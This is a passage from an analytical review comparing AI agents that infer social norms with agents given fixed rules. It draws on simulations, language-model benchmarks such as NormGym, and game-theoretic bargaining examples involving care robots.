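The newcomer accepted the overlapping rules because it updated its belief in each rule as if that rule were the only one. This saves a lot of computation, since 68 candidate rules can combine into more than 10²⁰ different sets. But it also means that when one rule already explains what people do, the newcomer doesn't become less likely to believe another rule that would explain the same behavior.

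The same shortcut could be much more harmful with sanctions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often sanction others through silence, avoidance or exclusion, without indicating which rule was broken. Suppose the care robot enters the study with wet laundry while the father is on the phone, and he glares at it. He might object to the robot entering, to the laundry or to the interruption. The robot gives each of these three possible rules a prior of 0.1, and thinks a glare has a probability of 0.9 if at least one exists and 0.03 if none does. For a single rule, that is the same 30-to-1 evidence as before.

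A robot that updates the rules together raises the probability of each to only about 0.34 after the first glare, because any one of them would explain it. A second glare raises each to about 0.37, and they can hardly go higher until the robot tries entering without the laundry, or asks. A robot that updates each rule separately raises all three to 0.77 after the first glare and to 0.99 after the second, so it becomes almost certain of three rules when there may be only one.

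*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) keeps parts of this approach. Its agents also assume that others share norms, and they adjust their learning rate as they go to make their beliefs more stable. Language models over-learned in a similar way in recent tests, which the next section discusses. They copied a community's idiosyncratic habits along with the norm it enforced.

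### A society of learners

The 300-step result relies on experienced agents who set a good example. Oldenburg and Tan also simulated six agents with limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice, so the experienced agents gradually disappeared. The group kept a prohibition on taking apples where few were left, even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but it eventually forgot all its obligations, even when they lived for 600.

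One reason was that obligations applied only to certain roles, and a novice had just one other agent in its role to learn from. Another was that the agents chose which norms to follow at random, weighted by how probable each norm was, instead of waiting for a norm's probability to reach 0.95. They chose again every ten steps. If an obligation dropped out of the set while an agent was on its way to the river, the agent went back to collecting apples. The others then had even less evidence that the obligation existed.

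So one agent's uncertainty can make the norm harder for the next agent to learn. An agent that had been told the norm would have kept going to the river, and the novices could have learned from it. This is an advantage of fixed rules, though it benefits the group more than the agent that follows them.

Learners can also create norms. Oldenburg and Tan put three novices together with no norms to learn, and the novices still came to agree on some by trying out rules and taking one another's compliance as evidence for them. Many of these rules were silly, such as not moving while facing east.

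### Learning by trial and error

An agent can also learn norms without a list of candidate rules, by acting and finding out what earns a reward. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how groups learn this way in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), and published a fuller account in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

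In the simulated world, eight agents at a time look for berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent starts earning only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many others, so it can't easily tell which one did the harm. Agents can also fire a beam at one another, which takes 35 points from the target and 20 from the shooter.

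The researchers compared three versions of this world. The first had no taboos. In the second, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the other agents' view but not in its own, and whoever then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third kept this taboo and added a silly rule, an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries only when there was a taboo, because punishment came much sooner after eating than the poisoning did. After the initial learning, groups with a taboo also earned more in total, even counting what they lost through punishment. An agent with a preset rule against the poisonous colour would have had a large advantage over the learning agents in the world without taboos. But in the world with the silly rule, which made a harmless berry taboo, the same agent would lose 35 points, almost nine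 berries' worth, each time another agent punished it for eating that berry.

The silly rule, a taboo on a harmless berry, made agents better at avoiding the poison. Agents had to learn to punish before they could learn to comply, because they had no reason to obey a taboo that nobody enforced. Spotting and catching a violator takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gave them more practice. Köster and colleagues found that groups with the silly rule earned more only in the middle stages of training. The benefit later disappeared, perhaps because the group was still putting effort into maintaining a rule that protected nobody. The advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, with more colours or a longer delay, but it didn't increase steadily.

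Köster's agents trained for about a billion steps, and the silly rule helped them roughly between 300 and 600 million. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer needed 300 steps, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two ways of learning. The newcomer already had a list of possible norms and a working model of its world, while Köster's agents started with raw pixels and had to learn to see, move and aim. They also had no competent society to join, because all of them were beginners and at first fired their beams more or less at random. A newcomer among skilled enforcers would probably learn to comply much faster, since trial and error works best when punishment is quick and certain.

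An agent that learns norms by trial and error has to break them to learn them, even with more computing power. A developer can let it make its mistakes in simulation, where they bother no one, but only for norms the developer knows about. If a rule against entering the study exists in just one house, a robot that learns this way has to go in and be scolded, perhaps several times.

### What silly rules reveal

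A newcomer needs to know a rule, but it also helps to know whether people will enforce it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model in which silly rules, which they illustrated with the Awá's arrows, help newcomers find this out.

Members of a group know all its rules but don't know how many of the other members are punishers, who act against violations. In each interaction, an outsider has a chance to break a rule, with one member as the potential victim and another as a bystander. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. The potential victim gains 1 from compliance with an important rule and loses 1 from a violation, while silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff. Leaving aside other costs, membership is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers. Members can leave for a payoff of zero, and those who leave don't come back, because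 outside the group they learn nothing that could change their minds.

Silly rules help with this inference because a bystander who enforces one is a punisher, and punishers also enforce important rules. The model adds silly interactions to the important ones without replacing any. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction, instead of one.

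Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if enforcement is free, the disadvantage of not knowing the share of punishers approaches zero as silly rules become more common. Suppose a proportion d of interactions involve silly rules, and a member watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding whether to stay. If d is 0.99, it watches 10 interactions, of which on average 0.1 are important. If d is 0.9999, it watches 100, of which 0.01 are important. As d approaches 1, the member can therefore learn as much as it likes about enforcement at almost no risk.

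But enforcement usually takes resources. In the model, punishers give up a small part of their payoff in every interaction to signal that they will act. The researchers simulated groups of 100 members, 60 per cent of them punishers, and ran 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. When members already had a firm and accurate idea of how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden. When signalling took 0.02 from a punisher's payoff in each interaction, the groups with the most silly rules quickly collapsed. If nine in ten interactions are silly, a punisher loses 0.2 to signalling for every important interaction, which is all that a victim can expect to gain from one (0.6 − 0.4).

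The results changed when members were unsure how many punishers their group had. They still began with an estimate of 60 per cent, but meeting a single non-punisher would lower it to 40 per cent, compared with 59 for a confident member. When signalling reduced members' payoffs only slightly, about three quarters of the groups in which nine in ten interactions involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules collapsed more often, and the survivors lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40 per cent of members were actually punishers, members did better to leave, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

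Silly rules give a norm-inferring agent more chances to see whether people enforce their rules, but each is also one more rule to learn, and one that the agent can't guess from its purpose. The model leaves out this learning burden because its members know the rules from the start. Köster's simulations don't show how large the burden is either, because the researchers decided which berries were taboo. An agent that is told the rules doesn't need to learn them, but if it never checks whether people still enforce them, it may stay in a group that no longer protects it.

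Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also argue that a learner should keep track of which rules are silly. Otherwise it may expect speeding rules to vary from place to place as much as dress codes do. And when it can't follow every rule, it may neglect all of them equally. A care robot that is running late should bring the medicine on time and skip the family's special way of folding napkins. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer would not have made this distinction, because its penalty for breaking a prohibition was always the same.

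Agents with fixed rules could create a problem for everyone else. A designer might reasonably give self-driving cars only the important rules of the road. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether many such cars would give human drivers fewer chances to see whether others enforce the rules, and so make the whole system less robust.

### Noisy norms

Inference is harder when people react inconsistently. Suppose the father also scolds when he has slept badly, so a scolding for entering the study is only three times as likely if there is a rule as if there isn't. One scolding then raises the probability of a rule from 0.1 to 0.25. The robot needs five scoldings to pass 0.95, but would need only two if a scolding were 30 times as likely with a rule as without one.

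Noise can also prevent a society from settling on a norm. Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2023), in *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, simulated agents that eat from a common food supply. Each agent has a typical amount that it eats, a limit on how much others can eat before it punishes them, and a typical severity of punishment. Its offspring inherit these traits, with occasional mutations. In some simulations the agents acted on their traits exactly, while in others their behaviour varied randomly around those traits.

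Without noise, agents punished one another often at first, but less as they converged on a shared idea of how much to eat, which differed between simulations. With noise, the norms remained unstable and the agents went on punishing one another. Their populations were much smaller, although there was plenty of food. The researchers later found a programming error in how traits mutated and ran the simulations again. The corrected results no longer showed that agents in noisy societies ate more, but they still showed smaller populations and more punishment. Natural selection did not remove the noise, perhaps because an agent gains little by becoming consistent while its neighbours are not.

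These agents inherited their behaviour and didn't infer anything, so the simulation doesn't show how much a learner would lose. It does suggest that fixed rules would be little protection, because an agent that always eats the same amount still gets punished when its neighbours' tolerance changes from one moment to the next. Even the agent told the norm loses most of its advantage, because hardly any stable norm exists.

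Random errors in what agents expect can have the opposite effect from random errors in what they do. *Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) models a group of 20 that needs some of its members to monitor the rest. A member gives up 1 point by contributing to the common pool. In one setting, a member who doesn't contribute can expect to lose a quarter of a point for each monitor, so contributing is the better choice only if there are more than four monitors. The institution is hard to start because nobody wants to join before enough others have. In the model, the group needed fewer cooperators to start it when members misjudged the expected punishment at random, even though their errors were not biased in either direction.

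Errors in estimating punishment can increase contributions when there are few monitors and reduce them when there are more. With three monitors, the expected punishment is 0.75. A member who overestimates it by 40 per cent thinks it is 1.05 and contributes, while one who underestimates it by 40 per cent doesn't contribute, but wouldn't have done so anyway. With five monitors, the expected punishment is 1.25. A member who underestimates it by 40 per cent thinks it is 0.75 and stops contributing, while one who overestimates it behaves no differently. A robot that joins an established household is in a situation more like the one with five monitors, where misjudging how people will react mostly leads to violations.

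## Language-model agents told a norm or left to infer it

With language models, researchers can directly measure the disadvantage of inferring a norm by stating it to a model in one test, leaving the same model to infer it in another, and comparing the results. *NormGym* does this with 50 arbitrary norms, all silly rules that a model could hardly have learned from its training data.

### A newcomer in a café

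Each norm governs a small simulated community on a grid laid out like a café, a library or one of eight other public places. The model under test is the newcomer. It has an errand with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it moves one square or waits. Five to nine scripted agents run their own errands, wearing shirts in three colours that mark their social groups.

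The norms belong to four families:

- 12 access norms limit where agents may go, for example by forbidding them to leave through the left door.
- 11 procedure norms limit how or when they may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- 16 coordination norms fix the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to bend, zigzag or follow the wall.
- 11 allocation norms divide up shared space, for example by giving each shirt colour its own exit.

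An agent can physically break the norm, but if it does, it loses 20 points, as much as it earns for reaching both goals, and a red X visible to everyone marks it for one step. One scripted agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer may also see another agent sanctioned.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and keeps a written guess at the norm, which it can revise after every step. The researchers then freeze the last guess and send the newcomer on six new errands, three in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. An errand is a joint success if the newcomer reaches both goals without any violations.

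### The same model with and without the rule

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved joint success on 44.0 per cent of the café errands when it had to infer the norm and 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm. In unfamiliar places the figures were 40.7 and 88.7 per cent. When the models had to infer the norm, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, with 55.3 per cent in the café, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0 per cent. None of the four smaller open models scored above 4 per cent.

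| Norm family | GPT-5.6 Sol, told | GPT-5.6 Sol, inferring | Claude Opus 5, inferring | Best human, inferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 100.0% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Procedure | 84.8% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 100% |
| Coordination | 91.7% | 20.8% | 66.7% | 88% |
| Allocation | 84.8% | 48.5% | 30.3% | 67% |
| All | 90.7% | 44.0% | 55.3% | 88% |

The gap of almost 47 points is GPT-5.6 Sol's disadvantage against the same model told the norm. Telling it the norm removed about five in six of its failures. In the rest, it failed to act on a rule it had been given, which better inference wouldn't prevent. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, found both difficulties in text games. Language models were uneven at inferring hidden rules from demonstrations, and having to carry out a procedure step by step held them back further.

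The gap also appears outside social norms. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which changes the rules of arithmetic, most models given the new rule and no examples could beat a model given 512 examples and no rule.

Queues were by far the hardest norm for GPT-5.6 Sol to infer, although it followed them well once it knew the shape. A newcomer needs one fact to learn which door is forbidden, but a queue's shape depends on where several agents stand and in what order. Having to infer the norm also reduced the share of goals the model reached, from 99.7 per cent when it was told the norm to 86.3 per cent.

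Each overall percentage for a model is based on 50 norms, with three errands and one learning period per norm. Chance could easily move such a percentage by five points, so it might account for Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't plausibly explain a 47-point gap.

Joint success counts only what happens after the 200 learning steps, so it omits the sanctions that the newcomer incurred while learning. Counting them would widen the gap for an agent on a short visit. On the other hand, a real newcomer could keep correcting its guess, but this one could not.

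The researchers also tested a planner that always takes the shortest route and has no information about the norm. It scored zero only because they had designed every test errand so that the shortest route broke the norm, to keep agents from complying by accident. This score therefore isn't evidence of how well preset rules work in general, since the shortest route may well be acceptable on an ordinary errand.

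For a fairer comparison with preset rules, suppose a designer gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rule that matches the community's real norm with probability q, and that a wrong rule always leads to failure. Its joint success is then 0.907q, which exceeds 44 per cent if q is above about 0.49. To beat Opus 5's inference, the designer would have to be right about 61 per cent of the time. A designer who picked at random from the 50 norms would be right 2 per cent of the time, but one who had spent an afternoon in the café might well be right often enough to pass either threshold.

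People succeeded on 88 per cent of the norms (22 of 25), but this figure counts only the best result for each norm. It is therefore misleading to compare it with the similar score of the model that was told the norm. Fifty participants attempted two norms each, so about four people tried each one. If every attempt had a 41 per cent chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed 88 per cent of the time. A typical participant may therefore have done no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The result does show that the norms can be learned, which was the researchers' main reason for including people.

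### Learning mostly from its own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking norms and being sanctioned. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience.

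In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Between steps 40 and 96 it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction, but it kept the belief until it received a sanction itself. If such an unpunished move were 90 per cent as likely with the rule as without it, a Bayesian learner that treated the moves as independent would multiply the odds that the rule exists by 0.9¹⁷³, or about one in 80 million.

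The design of the test may exaggerate this weakness. The prompt points out a sanction on the newcomer but not the marks on other agents, which the model has to detect for itself. The model's memory of ordinary steps also goes back only ten steps, so it never had all 173 moves available at once.

Evidence from group chats suggests that stronger models learn something about norms by watching others. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put six models into simulated chats whose other members followed a hidden norm and reacted when the model broke it. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more often others had demonstrated the norm before the model's first breach, the less often the model broke it afterwards (rank correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The four open models showed no such relationship. The correlation may partly reflect differences between norms, because a model tends to break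 an easy norm less often and also later, after it has seen more demonstrations.

Models backed down more often after direct callouts (80 per cent) than after sanctions that took the form of mocking parody (61 per cent). Opus 4.7 backed down most often, after 84 per cent of all sanctions. But an apology alone could count as backing down, so backing down doesn't prove that the model had worked out the rule.

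Even when a model in *NormGym* found the norm, it often added other rules. Opus 5's final guesses frequently contained four or more rules, and 43 per cent of the rules it stated had no basis in the norm. For one queue, it correctly worked out where to join and how to advance, but it also concluded that agents had to take a particular route to the exit and keep out of certain areas. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer also tended to add rules, and each extra rule can lead an agent to take a detour or wait.

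The researchers trained two kinds of neural-network agents by trial and error, separately on each norm and for a million steps. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the agents reached at least 98 per cent of their goals in the café. With the penalties, they reached only 11 and 16 per cent. They waited on more than half of all steps, and in about a fifth of the test errands they did nothing else. Their joint success was 8.0 and 12.7 per cent, hardly better than without the penalties. This resembles the over-compliance that Calfee and Craswell predicted for firms unsure of a legal limit, except that these agents missed most of their goals and complied only slightly more.

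Deliberating about what others are doing can also use up an agent's resources. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), groups of ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs. In some groups, agents could see what another agent had chosen and earned. A simple algorithm earned more when it could see this, but three small language models showed no clear benefit and earned 30 to 52 per cent less per token, the unit of text that a model processes. One of them, Qwen3-14B, failed to choose in 19 per cent of rounds when it could see others' choices, compared with 2 per cent when it was alone, because long deliberation could use up its token allowance before it acted.

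These agents were learning about payoffs, not norms, and nobody sanctioned them. But an agent that has to infer norms has the same problem whenever it has limited time to decide, while an agent with a fixed rule can act at once.

### Small gains from training

A developer might hope to train a model to infer norms better. The researchers behind *NormGym* tried this with a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using 33 of the norms for training and 17 others from the same four families for testing. They trained it in four ways:

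| Training task | Accuracy on the task itself, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose a compliant action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The untrained model had a joint success of zero. Training clearly improved performance on the tasks themselves, but little of the improvement carried over to communities with an unfamiliar norm. The best result was seven successes in 51 attempts (17 norms with three errands each). The trained models still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might benefit more.

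### Silent exclusion in a debate

In the experiments of Wynn and colleagues, the newcomer gets much less information than it would from a red X on the exact move that broke the norm. Three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions, and two of them share a writing norm that is hidden from the third, the newcomer. The experiments use 48 such norms, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 30 words, or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's last message follows the norm, the others share their reasoning with it, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

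The newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, goes through 50 questions with three rounds of discussion each. It mostly watches the other two agents at first and mostly takes part later. The simplest version, which only remembers its last ten debates, largely failed to follow the norms and answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. Replacing Gemma with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, improved compliance only slightly.

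Wynn and colleagues then added a second language model that edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four methods:

1. Direct Edit rewrites the draft to resemble the other members' messages, without stating a rule.
2. Infer + Edit first puts the norm into words and then applies it.
3. The contrastive method compares accepted messages with refused ones.
4. The theory-of-mind method estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

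All four could improve compliance, but the results varied widely. Direct Edit was the most reliable and followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent when Gemma 4 31B did the editing, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. An agent that has to state a norm before following it can evidently do worse than one that imitates, because any error in the stated norm carries over into what the agent does next.

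The kind of norm also mattered. Newcomers followed norms requiring a small insertion, such as a symbol, 61 per cent of the time, but norms requiring an exact number of something only 17 per cent of the time. Language models can struggle with exact counts even when asked for them outright. The main comparisons didn't include a newcomer that was told the norm, so, unlike the *NormGym* comparison, they don't show whether newcomers failed to infer a norm or failed to carry it out.

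The memory-only newcomer was also handicapped by its instructions, which told it to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others refused to engage but never mentioned a norm. The editing models' instructions told them to match the group's patterns or look for a hidden convention, so some of the improvement may come from this hint rather than the method.

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested how much a hint that a norm might exist helps models follow it. The researchers showed eight models a group chat in which other members had followed an unstated norm two or three times, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". The model then wrote the next message. The test involved no sanctions. When the researchers mentioned that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm, compliance rose from 47.4 to 81.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and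 from 36.8 to 84.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 barely changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse.

The scores without the hint are low partly because the researchers had discarded chats in which another Gemini model complied by default. The large gains still matter for the comparison with fixed rules, because even a designer who doesn't know a household's norms can tell a robot that the household has some.

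Models need this kind of reminder even for norms they probably know. *NormAct* (2026) tested three planners for physical agents and found that they didn't reliably follow familiar social norms without prompting. But a reminder can't close the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, because the newcomer in that test already had to write down a guess at the norm.

### Copying habits that nobody enforces

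An agent can follow a norm without knowing which behaviour the group enforces. Wynn and colleagues tested for this by giving individual group members habits unrelated to the norm, such as putting a star in every message. Nobody sanctioned newcomers for leaving these habits out. Newcomers that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the editing model wrote that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

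A single accepted message without a star would have been enough to show that the norm doesn't require one. But Direct Edit's instructions were only to make the draft consistent with the patterns in earlier conversations, which didn't require this inference. The contrastive and theory-of-mind methods, whose instructions were to find the rule that set the members apart from the newcomer, copied somewhat less, but still a good deal.

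Copying can be sensible when a newcomer isn't sure what the group requires. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a habit is compulsory, and that a newcomer excluded for skipping it would lose 10 points. Skipping it then loses 2 points on average. The newcomer should therefore add a star if doing so takes 0.1 points' worth of effort, but shouldn't copy a habit that takes 5 points' worth.

Wynn and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet, which alone can take more than 100 words. The newcomer and the editing model were both told about the limit but kept copying the habits. Accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly all methods and models, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, previously the best editor. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless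 actions when copying has a downside, according to psychological research cited in the paper.

*NormGym* seems to contradict this. It retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms the model had followed perfectly, this time giving all the scripted agents an extra habit, such as leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still had perfect joint success on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm.

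The two results conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the small models that did most of the editing in the debates. It also had clearer evidence, since a red X marks one specific move, while "No response." could refer to anything in a message.

The choice of cases also affected the result. The eight norms were ones that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, and none involved queues, its weakest family of norms. A model that is confident of the real norm is less likely to infer another. GPT-5.6 Sol might have copied more of the added habits if the researchers had attached them to norms it handled less well.

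The experiments also measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit, whereas joint success falls only if the newcomer breaks the norm or fails to finish, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have copied some pauses and still scored 100 per cent. Its performance dropped on only two norms, both about forbidden doors. In both cases the habit was pausing after every move, and in one the model took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way.

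*NormGym*'s test was harder in one respect, though, because all the scripted agents shared the extra habit, which made it look much more like a norm than one debater's fondness for stars. GPT-5.6 Sol's six perfect scores are therefore good evidence that a strong model can ignore an irrelevant habit when it knows the norm and the sanctions are clear, but both conditions are often missing in an ordinary household.

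### Newer models

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest. For newer models, the nearest comparison is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November 2026 scores of 100 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 98 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record earlier that year with 30.2 per cent, compared with 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

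Some of the improvement may come from how the testers ran the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet of ARC Prize in effect conceded that the original settings had disadvantaged GPT-5.6 Sol. But newer models also learn from little experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed levels in fewer actions than the human baseline.

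*NormGym* includes none of these newer models. They would probably do better at inferring its norms, but results on the ARC-AGI-3 games don't show how much better. Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on those games but only 11 points higher on norms. Players also learn from the results of their own moves, which is the kind of evidence the older models already used best. The games don't test whether newer models can learn a norm from someone else's scolding. If they can, the gap between inferring a norm and being told it should shrink quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored above 90 per cent when told the norm, so a better model has far more room to improve at inferring norms than at following them.

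## Flexible agents against partners who will not adjust

An agent could infer every norm correctly and still do badly because its partners won't adjust. The fixed-rule agent here is the committed agent, such as the robot that always cleans the hall at eight. Its performance depends largely on how many of the other agents are also committed.

### Mornings or evenings

Suppose the care robot and the neighbours' robot carry both households' shopping upstairs together, either in the morning or in the evening. Neither can lift it alone, so if they turn up at different times, nothing gets carried. Mornings suit the neighbours' robot much better. The table gives the payoff for the neighbours' robot first and the care robot's second.

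| | Care robot comes in the morning | Care robot comes in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' robot comes in the morning | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Neighbours' robot comes in the evening | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which calls such a game a bargaining problem. Both players want to agree, but they prefer different agreements. A reasonable principle supports each option. Mornings give the larger total (5 instead of 4), while evenings give the worse-off robot more (2 instead of 1). Tossing a coin each day gives the robots 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, a standard proposed by the mathematician John Nash. A neighbour that insists on mornings may therefore be following a respectable norm, and the care robot can't prove the neighbour wrong by observing it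 more carefully.

If the neighbours' robot is committed to mornings, the care robot gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting on evenings. A norm-inferring robot that recognises the commitment will yield, so it does better against this partner than a robot committed to evenings. It still gets less than the 2 it would have had if the neighbours' robot had yielded.

A player's Stackelberg value is the highest payoff it can get by committing to a strategy to which the other player then best responds. That value is 4 for the neighbours' robot and 2 for the care robot. Each robot gets its value only if the other yields, so they can't both get theirs.

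### How many others are committed

Now imagine that the care robot meets many robots in the neighbours' position, and that a share p of them are committed to mornings. The rest yield to a committed partner, and two flexible robots split the days evenly between mornings and evenings. A care robot committed to evenings gets 0 from committed partners and 2 from flexible ones, or 2(1 − p) on average. A flexible care robot gets 1 from committed partners and 1.5 from flexible ones, which averages

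p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 0.5p.

Commitment pays only if 2(1 − p) is larger than 1.5 − 0.5p, which means that p has to be below one third.

| Share of partners committed to mornings | Care robot committed to evenings | Flexible care robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 33.3% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.10 |

A care robot that commits can gain at most 0.5, when every partner is flexible, and lose at most 1, when no partner is.

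The same threshold applies to the other side. If a share q of care robots are committed to evenings, a neighbour's robot gets 4(1 − q) by committing to mornings and 3 − q by staying flexible, so it should commit only if q is below one third. Once more than a third of the care robots have committed, the neighbours' robots do better by staying flexible, which makes commitment more attractive to the remaining care robots. Whichever side commits first therefore tends to keep its advantage. This gives both sides a reason to commit early, before they have learned much about each other, and if both commit, the shopping stays downstairs.

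These figures are for a flexible robot that always recognises a committed partner. If the care robot recognises only half of them, and insists on evenings with the other half, its average falls to 1.5 − p. Commitment then gives a higher average as long as p is below one half. So an agent that is bad at inferring what its partners will do has more reason to follow a fixed rule.

Slow inference by the partner, by contrast, makes commitment less worthwhile, because the committed agent gains nothing until the partner notices the commitment. Suppose a flexible neighbour gives in only after k failed meetings. Over n days, the committed care robot gets 2(n − k) and a flexible one gets 1.5n, so commitment is better only if n is greater than 4k. If the neighbour gives in after three failed meetings, the two robots have to work together for more than 12 days before commitment is the better choice.

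### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when two developers train agents separately, each with its own idea of fairness. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained agents cooperated. In the repeated mornings-and-evenings game, the same learning algorithm settled on mornings in some training runs and evenings in others, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

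The researchers' remedy is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. They tested it in a game in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. The agents can collect a "cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and one benefits from it more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". Under a utilitarian norm, the agents should always go for cooperation coins, because this maximises their total reward. An inequity-averse norm lets the agent that benefits less occasionally take a disagreement coin as compensation.

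Agents with a single norm punished any partner that departed from it, so they sometimes treated compensation as cheating. A norm-adaptive agent first checks whether its partner is following another norm on its list. If so, it draws a norm from the list again. It punishes only if it detects real cheating. In the table, a score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by one of the two norms, and 0 is the score they would get by always punishing each other.

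| First agent accepts | Second agent: utilitarian only | Second agent: inequity-averse only | Second agent: both norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both norms | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing, a utilitarian first agent with an inequity-averse second agent, scored 0.12. Swapping their norms raised the score to 0.92, probably because each agent's norm then favoured the other. Disagreement about norms therefore seems to be harmful mainly when each agent's norm favours itself. Making just one agent flexible was enough to improve the original pairing, raising the score to 0.69 if it was the second agent and to 0.91 if it was the first.

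These scores measure joint success, so they don't show which agent gave way. Stastny and colleagues point out that an agent willing to follow either norm will follow the inequity-averse norm whenever its partner accepts nothing else. In the shopping game, a flexible neighbour facing a care robot committed to evenings gets 2, but could have got 4 if the robot had yielded.

They also prove that better design can't remove this problem entirely. In the shopping game, an agreement on mornings is stable only if the care robot can't gain by insisting on evenings, so insisting can earn it at most the 1 that it gets from mornings. Similarly, an agreement on evenings is stable only if the neighbours' robot can earn at most 2 by insisting on mornings. Two robots that both insist could reach these payoffs by meeting in the morning on a third of the days, in the evening on another third, and failing to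 meet on the rest. If they alternated and never failed to meet, the care robot would average 1.5 by insisting and would have no reason to accept mornings, so some failed meetings are necessary to keep the agreement stable.

The researchers call this a trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation. Norm-inferring agents do face this trade-off, but committed agents do badly at robust cooperation. Two robots with opposite commitments get 0 every day unless they have a special arrangement for handling clashes. The experiments also made flexibility easier than it would usually be, because the agents knew each other's payoffs and the researchers had given them the list of possible norms.

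### How much a partner can take from a learner

Many flexible agents have no list of norms and learn only which actions bring high payoffs. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail how far a partner can exploit them. Most of this work concerns no-regret algorithms, whose average payoff over many rounds comes close to what the best single action would have given, whatever the other player did.

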